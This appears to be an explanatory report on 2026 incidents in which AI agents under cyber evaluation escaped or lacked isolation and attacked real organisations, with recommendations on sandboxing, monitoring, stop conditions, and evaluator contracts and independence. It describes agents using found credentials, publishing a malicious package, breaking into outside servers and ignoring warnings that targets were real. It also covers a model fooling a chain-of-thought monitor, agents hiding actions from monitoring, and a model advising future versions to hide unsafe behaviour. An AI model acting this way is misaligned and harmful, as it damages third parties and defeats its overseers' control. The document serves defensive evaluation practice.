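OpenAI (2026) reports that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But AISI had not told the agents what they could use the open internet for. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope. This may have pushed agents towards real targets, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with correct instructions also turned to real targets.

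On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within about an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself.

Some agents also used what others had left behind. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. AISI ran the agents in isolated virtual machines, but the runs were not independent because the agents shared the internet.

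AISI has since changed its policy so that internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### The misconfigured tests at Irregular

The models tested at Irregular should have had no internet access. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without a connection, but the test machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one test, the fictional target also shared its name with a real web domain. Irregular typically checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but it missed this little-known domain.

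Anthropic discovered the problem because of an accident at OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own evaluation runs on 23 July and stopped its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

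| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and could not abort the task | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's information | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | It found a real company with almost the same name as the target | Reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
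| Mythos 5 | It reached the internet with credentials it found during the task | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | It could not reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

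Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that the April incident had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught it. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

Other developers had also used Irregular's tests. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited the real website with the matching name and had used credentials it found to operate the site. According to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*, Meta disclosed that a misconfiguration had given one of its models internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service. The Record reported that Irregular had not said how many incidents there were.

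Google's case is the least documented. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar commentary by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

Irregular traces all its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario and only one depended on the shared name. All of them involved the unintended connection. A better check on names would have protected one company, but Mythos 5 could still have published its package.

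### How the Hugging Face breach differed

The Hugging Face breach began during OpenAI's own testing, with no outside evaluator involved, in an environment OpenAI had isolated from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a package-registry proxy, a program that fetches software for the test machines, and got out through it. They then moved across OpenAI's research systems and entered Hugging Face's production servers, apparently looking for information that would help them solve or cheat the test. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

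A simple test of whether the machines could reach the internet would have exposed the fault at Irregular. OpenAI's environment might well have passed the test, because nobody knew about the flaw. OpenAI needed a second barrier to contain those models. At AISI, the test would have confirmed a connection that the staff already knew about. The mistake there was to keep allowing that connection as models became more capable.

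### Why the model's judgement is not enough

Anthropic first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in their reasoning. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on that written reasoning. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had been reckless about possible harm.

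A clearer warning would not necessarily have solved the problem. When Anthropic replayed the incident and stated unambiguously that a server was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. But Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model often continued its attack on the software project after researchers had repeatedly told it that the targets were real people outside the test. The two teams replayed different incidents, which may explain the difference, but an evaluator can't know in advance how the model will respond.

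Mythos 5 seems to be an unusually bad case. When Anthropic replayed the AISI transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Still, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in models from several companies. AISI (2026) now holds that evaluation environments must prevent harm even if the models don't behave as expected.

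### Writing the scope and checking the task

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It has resumed them, but it now asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows internally. These practices and the ones that NIST and two other US agencies published in October together provide most of what an evaluator needs.

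The evaluator and the developer should first sign a document that specifies which systems the agent may attack, what it may do to them and which networks it may use. It should also specify whether the environment has internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about this.

Anthropic wants the prompt to state the same limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because it still applies if the environment is faulty. A model that was told it had no access and then finds a working connection has some reason to think that everything it can reach is part of the exercise.

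Replays of the Opus 4.7 incident support this advice. The model acted against the real company's site in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record that showed a long-established business left the rate almost unchanged at 67%. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model already recognised that the company was real, so its behaviour depended on whether it had permission.

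Instructions in a prompt can lose their effect during a long run. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before its next step, the model stopped in 90% of replays, but in only 40% when three turns separated the reminder from the action. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The reminders in the replays came when the model was already close to a harmful action, so limits stated at the start may work better than the figures suggest. It would be easy to have the harness repeat those limits throughout the run.

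Evaluators need to check before every run that their invented domain names are still unregistered, because people register new domains all the time. They can avoid these checks by giving fictional sites names that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing.

Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task has a solution. A good way to do this is to have a person or script solve it by the intended route, using the same prompt and environment as the agent. This would probably have exposed AISI's faulty prompts, but it would not have helped with Opus 4.6, which broke a target that had been working. The harness should therefore keep checking during the run that the target is still reachable.

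### Testing the isolation

By default, Anthropic wants cyber evaluations to run in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, the interface that passes text to the model and returns its output. Evaluators have to verify this configuration before every evaluation.

An evaluator can test whether the sandbox is sealed by setting up a harmless server on the internet and trying to contact it from inside. The evaluator should try the server's name and its numerical address, both directly and through any proxy, from every machine the agent might take over and with any credentials the agent might find. Checking only the agent's starting machine is not enough, since Mythos 5 got out using credentials from the exercise. Every attempt should fail, and the outside server should have no record of a visit.

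This procedure finds open connections but not unknown flaws like the one in OpenAI's proxy. To find those, Anthropic asks evaluators to have the tested model look for weaknesses, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape. The model must stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise it closely, with internet access off and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

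A failed escape attempt is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw on each attempt, it will miss the flaw in ten attempts about 99% of the time, but will almost certainly find it during an evaluation with 5,000 runs. Anthropic therefore recommends testing the sandbox at length before evaluations that involve many runs. The second sandbox is also worth keeping for the evaluation itself.

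The American agencies advise operators to assume, when they build controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that nothing an agent leaves on a machine survives into the next run. The Vanguard USA reports that they also suggest canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent reaches somewhere it should not be. Single-use machines would not have stopped AISI's agents from sharing accounts, because the accounts were on a public website.

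Anthropic also requires evaluators to keep the model's API keys outside the sandbox. An agent that could read its own key might use it to run more, unmonitored copies of the model. A small relay program outside the sandbox can hold the key and attach it to each request, so the agent never sees it. The evaluator should also search the sandbox for any other credential that works outside the exercise.

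### Monitoring the run and stopping it

Irregular says most existing monitoring tools flag an agent's legitimate attacks as problems. Reviewers of a helpful-only model face the same difficulty. The incidents Irregular reports usually appeared hundreds of turns into a run. Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 runs of 500 actions each, or 2.5 million actions. A monitor that wrongly flags only 0.1% of them will produce 2,500 false alerts, probably alongside at most one real incident.

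Reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards is no better. If six runs in a large batch contain a breach, a reviewer who reads a random 5% of the batch has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it had generally run only automated reviews on samples afterwards.

Anthropic now requires a continuous monitor that is given the scope of the exercise and covers the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the run goes out of scope, the monitor must alert a person and end the exercise. A developer that requires this should give evaluators the raw chain of thought, because they can't monitor the model's reasoning without it.

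A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested a new chain-of-thought monitor on its past incidents, and it missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which block actions before they run, reliably catch this behaviour. But the company ran that test itself on incidents it already knew about, so the monitors could do worse on new ones.

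Network activity is the best first alarm. In a sealed environment, any attempt to contact an outside address is either an error or a violation, regardless of what is in the model's reasoning. AISI would have found violations harder to identify because its agents were allowed to download tools. A short list of approved download sites would have made most of the unsanctioned traffic easy to spot.

The evaluator should write the stop conditions before the run begins. A run should stop if the model contacts an unlisted address, or tries to message a real person or open an account with a real service. It should also stop if its target goes offline or its monitor fails. The US agencies recommend shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for unintended activity. If a run lasts more than a day, someone with the authority to stop it has to be reachable at night.

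The model also needs a working way to abort the task. After the early version of Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable, it tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness blocked the command. It tried seven more times and eventually broke into an outsider's machine. The testers could have found the fault in a minute by running the command once during setup.

The agencies advise operators to preserve the environment for investigators after a stop, and to check the monitors, logging, network lists and shutdown mechanisms before restarting any agents. They also want senior leaders to be satisfied that the risk is acceptable before work resumes.

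### Notification and records

The people an agent has attacked should be told first, because they may have to change passwords or remove malicious files. Anthropic notified the first three organisations within three days of identifying the incidents, although it had not reached one of them when it published its account. The TechRadar commentary says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. It also counts more than 80 unauthorised actions by agents in training and evaluation, compared with roughly 30 that four developers had disclosed, but does not explain its method.

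Other evaluators also need a warning. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July, including one that involved Mythos 5. The next day, AISI began testing the same model with open internet access. When a developer finds a containment failure, it should notify everyone testing that model the same day. When an evaluator finds one, it should give the same prompt notice to every developer that has used the affected environment.

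The American guidance defines two terms that both sides can use. A control incident is a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's limits on its task or oversight of it. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies ask organisations to report both voluntarily. The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an outsider causes by planting instructions, so an evaluation agreement should cover those separately.

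SC Media's commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", modelled on the records software teams keep of each change to a live system. A useful receipt would include the model version, the exact prompt, the version of the environment and its network rules, and the person who approved them. If an evaluator later found that one version of the environment had an open connection, it could use the receipts to list the affected runs in minutes and then recheck them.

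Anthropic's search shows how difficult this is without such a list. Its first review missed a set of transcripts from runs that had internet access. The company found them in August while collecting material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that were flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

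If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, no one could have reconstructed the January incident. Even if only the evaluator keeps the transcripts, the developer can keep a log of network connections and configurations for a year or more.

Irregular promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards for outside tests. Neither the white paper nor the review's findings appear to be public as of December 2026.

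### Isolation and realism

A test sealed off from the internet is less like a real attack. Attackers go online to find tools and look up documentation, and Irregular argues that some threat scenarios become less realistic without internet access. An agent might fail only because it lacked a program that any attacker could download in a minute, and the evaluator would then report the model as safer than it is.

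Evaluators can answer much of this objection by copying the approved software and documentation the agent needs onto a mirror, a server inside the sandbox that stands in for public download sites. They should load the mirror before the run and keep its contents fixed. A mirror that fetches missing items from the internet on request connects the sandbox to the outside, and OpenAI's models escaped through software of that kind.

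An evaluator can also measure how much the mirror affects the result by logging every request for something the mirror doesn't have. Suppose a model fails all 60 runs of a test, and 6 of them stalled because a tool was missing. With the missing tools, its success rate across the 60 runs could have been anything from 0% to 10%, by the same arithmetic as for refusals. The evaluator can add those tools and repeat the 6 runs.

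A simulated internet goes further by imitating websites, services and even people. AISI used other language models to do this when it tested GPT-6 Astra. The tested model may detect that the replies are artificial, which matters mainly in tests of behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 also described its environment as a simulation while it was attacking real systems.

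A few tests may still need a live internet connection, such as a test of whether an agent can set up servers with a commercial provider. Anthropic will consider exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope. This lets the developer influence the design of a test of its own model, so the evaluator should report any refused request alongside the results. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access.

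Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes a graduated approach proposed by the writer Ava Callegari. Tests would start on simulated networks, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations. Access to outside systems would be exceptional, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval for the riskier actions. If 20 actions in each run need approval and each approval takes five minutes, 60 runs will require 100 hours of staff time. Human approval is therefore feasible for a small test but not for thousands of runs.

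Evaluators can get a server owner's consent before a test, but even a supervised agent may contact strangers who have not consented. Tests of whether a model can deceive people should therefore use recruited or simulated participants.

### A pre-run checklist

| Check before the run | Incident it would have addressed |
|---|---|
| Both sides have signed a scope that says whether the environment has internet access. | Irregular's tests of Claude, which Anthropic believed were offline |
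| The prompt gives targets, permitted actions and rules for internet use as instructions. | The UK AISI incident, where the rules for using the internet were missing |
| Someone has checked every fictional name against live websites that day. | The attacks by Opus 4.7 and an OpenAI model on a real company's site |
| A person or script has solved the task with the final prompt and environment. | The UK AISI runs with faulty prompts |
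| Attempts to reach an outside server have failed from every machine in the exercise. | The Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases at Irregular |
| The model has tried to escape under supervision, and a second sandbox surrounds the first. | The Hugging Face breach |
| Software comes from a fixed copy inside the sandbox. | The Hugging Face breach, and UK AISI's reason for allowing internet access |
| The API key is outside the sandbox, and no credential inside it works elsewhere. | The Mythos 5 package incident, which began with credentials from the exercise |
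| A harmless out-of-scope request has triggered the live monitor, which blocked it, ended the run and alerted a person. | The UK AISI incident, which continued into a fourth day |
| The abort command works, and the run stops if the target goes offline. | The Opus 4.6 incident in January |
| Each side has a list of whom to notify, including other users of the model and the environment. | Google's four-month delay in confirming the Gemini breach, and UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 a day after Anthropic found its incidents |
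| The evaluator has saved the prompt, configuration and network rules, and will keep the connection logs for at least a year. | The January incident, which Anthropic's first review missed |

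## Setting terms for confidentiality, publication and payment

An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model may want to warn people about it, but has usually signed a contract that limits what it can say. Developers want these contracts before they share non-public models because careless publication could help attackers or competitors. Evaluators accept the limits because otherwise they could test only the public product.

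Developers have the stronger position in these negotiations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators. The agreed terms vary a lot. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) lists the publication arrangements it asked companies about. In the most open, evaluators can publish without the company's approval once the model is released. In the most restrictive, the company publishes the report itself after reviewing and possibly redacting it.

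### OpenAI's contract excerpts

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under these agreements, confidential information includes OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work the evaluator produces with them. Evaluators may use their work in non-commercial research, but must submit each publication to OpenAI and get written approval. OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review.

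A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. After an ordinary pre-release test, this part of the restriction ends when the model launches. But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of a model, so a helpful-only version stays non-public even after customers get the ordinary one. Its scores, which may be the best evidence of what the model can do, remain confidential unless OpenAI agrees to release them.

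The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator bound by them could not safely tell readers what it had agreed to leave out.

One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected while they remain secret. It uses different names for the parties, so it probably comes from a different contract, and some evaluators may not be covered by it. The excerpt also leaves unclear when the two years begin for something the evaluator discovered, since OpenAI never disclosed it to them. Even if the period starts when the evaluator learns the information, someone who learned something about GPT-5 in July 2025 would have to keep it confidential until July 2027, ten months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

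A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method would probably qualify. The mere fact that a model deceives its users seems less likely to, but a small non-profit may not want to argue that in court.

### A serious problem in a model that is never released

Suppose an evaluator runs an unreleased OpenAI model 200 times, and in 8 of those runs the model switches off the software that monitors it. OpenAI then decides not to sell the model but keeps using it for internal research. In a real case, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it frequently ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

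Under the published excerpts, the 4% figure is confidential, and no launch will change that. The evaluator can tell OpenAI about the figure and ask for permission to publish it. If OpenAI refuses, the evaluator may be able to publish after two years, provided its contract includes the two-year clause and the finding contains no trade secret. It can disclose what a law or court order requires, but it must try to limit the disclosure. The excerpts include no exception for voluntarily warning a government institute or another company, though the full contracts may contain other terms.

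Confidentiality makes sense for the transcripts, which might show how to disable the monitor. It is much harder to justify for the 4% figure, because a model in internal use can still harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face breach showed, and the public would have no system card in which to read about the problem.

A newer agreement has the same gap. Transluce, a research lab, began a pilot assessment at OpenAI in November 2026. It cannot publicly share results about internal-only models, according to the Substack writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

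### Redactions and attestations

Other 2026 agreements give evaluators more freedom to publish, or at least to say what they had to leave out. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of that review. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* covers METR's October agreement with Anthropic, and thezvi quotes Apollo's November terms with OpenAI.

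| Agreement | What the developer controls | What the evaluator may say about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published excerpts, 2025 | Approval of every publication | The excerpts give no right to mention them |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Redactions to a public summary of a 61-page report | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, with no veto | That the cuts are excessive, without revealing their content |
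| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Redactions of confidential material, including evidence | How the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

OpenAI may not ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is good but hard to enforce, because the evidence for an unfavourable finding is often confidential too, so OpenAI can cite a legitimate reason for removing it. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction is worth more, because readers who learn that OpenAI removed the evidence for a conclusion can ask why, and they know they are taking the conclusion on trust.

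Anthropic's agreement with METR limits the developer's discretion by fixing the categories before the work starts. This leaves the company less room to find a reason after it has seen the results. It could still interpret a category too broadly, so METR also needs its right to complain publicly.

Apollo also agreed to publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might say that a monitor was off for a week. The engineer may be mistaken, so it is reasonable to ask for confirmation. But if OpenAI declines and the relevant logs are outside the scope of the assessment, Apollo cannot publish the claim. It can say that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. How much readers learn from this will depend on whether Apollo can say what the attestation was about.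 OpenAI also gave attestations in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the deal. Apollo seems to have used this right already. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The article is brief and comes from a minor outlet, and how OpenAI uses its power to redact won't be clear until Apollo's two planned reports come out.

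An evaluator should also be free to announce that it reached no conclusion. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its past assessments, states that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Without such a statement, readers who know Apollo tested a model may assume it found nothing wrong.

Confidentiality can also cover the whole result. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini inside a secure enclave that hid AVERI's prompts from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned nothing from the test about how safe Gemini is. The test was still useful as a trial of the technology, and it suggests that enclaves have become more practical for large models since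 2025.

### Deadlines for dangerous findings

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants outside assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. The delay protects people when an attacker could exploit a flaw the assessors found. METR and Redwood, for example, found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They announced the finding on 22 October, about ten weeks after their review ended. By then OpenAI had told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though CNA notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

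The contract excerpts from 2025 set no deadline for an evaluator to report a dangerous finding or for OpenAI to respond. A good agreement would set both. For a severe finding, the evaluator could telephone the developer the same day and send a written report within three days, and the developer could reply within a week. The evaluator could publish after 90 days, a period that software security researchers commonly give companies to fix a flaw. The agreement should set the publication date in advance, so that the developer cannot delay publication indefinitely by not finishing the fix.

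Evaluators can publish many findings without waiting 90 days. A score on a biology test gives an attacker very little help, so the evaluator can publish it as soon as the developer has checked it for errors. A model's tendency to deceive may take much longer than 90 days to train away, and customers should know about it in the meantime. The evaluator can report that a jailbreak exists and how well it works, while keeping the prompts private.

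The contract should also name the people an evaluator may warn without asking permission. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for prompt and unfiltered communication with the company's board. A named contact at a government institute would help too, in case the board does nothing.

### Payment and independence

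OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, free use of its models or both, though some decline it. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results, which removes the most obvious incentive to write a favourable report. But an evaluator that writes a harsh report could still lose its next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this problem with CNBC (2026), asking whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable finding.

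An evaluator that specialises in unreleased models becomes less dependent on AI companies if it refuses their money, but it still needs them to share their models. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face breach, but NPR reports that it disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

METR can afford to refuse developers' money. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about five times its contributions for all of 2024. Smaller organisations may be unable to do the work without payment from developers.

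Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, but has said publicly that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. If developers paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators, evaluators would be less likely to lose future work over a critical report. But Accenture has another conflict of interest because it also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address this conflict.

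The Forum's letter would rule out such an arrangement. The Forum asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer, accept no payment that depends on their findings and keep full editorial control, and that developers not own or govern them. The prospect of a purchase could also influence an evaluator. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its November assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

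Disclosure is the easiest of these conditions to adopt. The Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Stosz and others published in 2025, sets out minimum operating conditions for an outside evaluation. It includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest that evaluators can answer in their reports. SecureBio used it after testing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing, but SecureBio got four. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Using AEF-1 did not get SecureBio more time, but readers can take the short testing period into account when they interpret the results.

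Beyond disclosure, the letter would limit non-disclosure agreements and permit only time-limited redactions that protect specified interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. OpenAI's 2025 clauses fall well short of this because their approval requirement is open-ended. Several signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from the terms they propose, although a rule against side business with developers would cost some evaluators money.

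Governments may eventually settle some of these questions. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind the bills, pointed out that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes government licensing of evaluators, told CNBC that without public oversight evaluators might start "rubber-stamping" to keep developers' business.

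### Legal protection for good-faith testing

An evaluator with a contract has permission to attack the model. Independent researchers who look for jailbreaks in a public product usually don't, and may be breaking its terms of service. The company can close their accounts or threaten to sue.

Longpre and others proposed a safe harbour for this work in 2024. Developers would promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers who test in good faith or take legal action against them. OpenAI switched off account bans for UK AISI, but ordinary researchers have no such arrangement. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises the proposal and reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. More than 350 researchers and advocates supported the idea in an open letter. They compared AI testing with conventional security research, which benefits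 from established disclosure norms, company promises and US Department of Justice safeguards.

Attackers could pretend to be researchers, so a safe harbour needs conditions. A developer could require researchers to report a flaw privately first, to avoid other people's data and to stop once they have demonstrated the problem. It could still suspend an account temporarily if it suspects real harm, as long as someone reviews the decision quickly. A safe harbour would not entitle a researcher to a helpful-only model.

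Contracted evaluators need protection as well, because a developer could sue them over a report or end their access. In its letter, the Forum asks for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. The Forum was still asking for this in September 2026, which suggests that progress since the 2024 proposal has been slow.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

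Contracts bind the evaluator, but evaluators also depend on the developer's employees feeling free to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, worked on safety and alignment. According to The Straits Times, the alleged violations included work involving an outside evaluation organisation.

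Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post, in which he adds that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

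Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned that other employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found clear policy violations and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to outside assessors. OpenAI did not publish its evidence, saying it generally keeps employment matters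 private.

Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. An employee could have broken a rule about sensitive information while helping an evaluator, and a company could use such a rule as a pretext. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Developers and evaluators can reduce this risk with a written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator and a promise not to punish anyone who follows it. A short record of each meeting would help settle later disputes. OpenAI's November terms for Apollo are more restrictive and include a list of employees approved in advance to talk to the assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before a substantive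 conversation. The list gives some employees clearer permission to talk, but others who have bad news may decide to say nothing.

### Clauses and how they can fail

The table includes cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists among its protocols. Such clauses usually restrict when someone can move to a competitor.

| Clause | Purpose | Failure it can cause |
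|---|---|---|
| Outputs of non-public models are confidential | Keeps hazardous answers and unannounced products secret | The public never hears about a serious flaw in a model used only internally |
| The developer approves each publication | Catches secrets and factual errors | The developer blocks or delays a report without giving a reason |
| Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets | Releases information that is no longer sensitive | The finding comes out after a newer model has replaced the one tested, or never |
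| Contract terms are confidential | Protects prices and other business details | Readers cannot tell what the evaluator had to leave out |
| The developer may redact confidential evidence | Hides attack details and training methods | Readers have to take the conclusion on trust |
| The evaluator may disclose redactions | Shows readers where evidence is missing | The notice is too vague to be useful |
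| Staff statements need an attestation | Keeps mistakes and rumours out of the report | The developer suppresses a true statement by declining to confirm it |
| The developer gets time to fix a flaw | Stops attackers from using it first | Repeated extensions delay publication indefinitely |
| Payment does not depend on results | Removes the reward for a favourable finding | The evaluator softens its report to win the next contract |
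| Evaluators observe a cooling-off period | Stops them from taking secrets to a rival | Specialists refuse the work because it limits their careers |
| Good-faith testers get a safe harbour | Protects them from lawsuits and account bans | Attackers claim to be researchers |
| Only approved staff may talk to evaluators | Limits leaks and gives those staff clear permission | Other employees keep quiet about problems |

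## Bringing evaluators inside the company

Companies wrote most of these terms for evaluators who test a model from their own offices. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also began embedding a few evaluators at the companies' offices, where they could study how a model came to behave as it does and what it does when the company uses it internally.

### What evaluators can learn inside

Evaluators can already get a lot of access remotely. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, along with raw chains of thought and OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR could use these to study the finished model's behaviour, but not how training had produced it.

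A model can learn bad behaviour that later training hides. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If such notes disappear by the final checkpoint, a remote tester can't tell whether the model has lost the tendency or only stopped showing it. An evaluator with earlier checkpoints and training records could find out when the notes began and what the training rewarded at the time.

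Evaluators also need to know what a model was trained to do. Palisade Research has studied whether models resist being shut down. Its chief of staff, John Steidley, argues that only access to training data and evaluation logs can establish whether a developer trained its model to do well on such a test, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. A model trained on the test may score well and still resist a shutdown in an unfamiliar situation.

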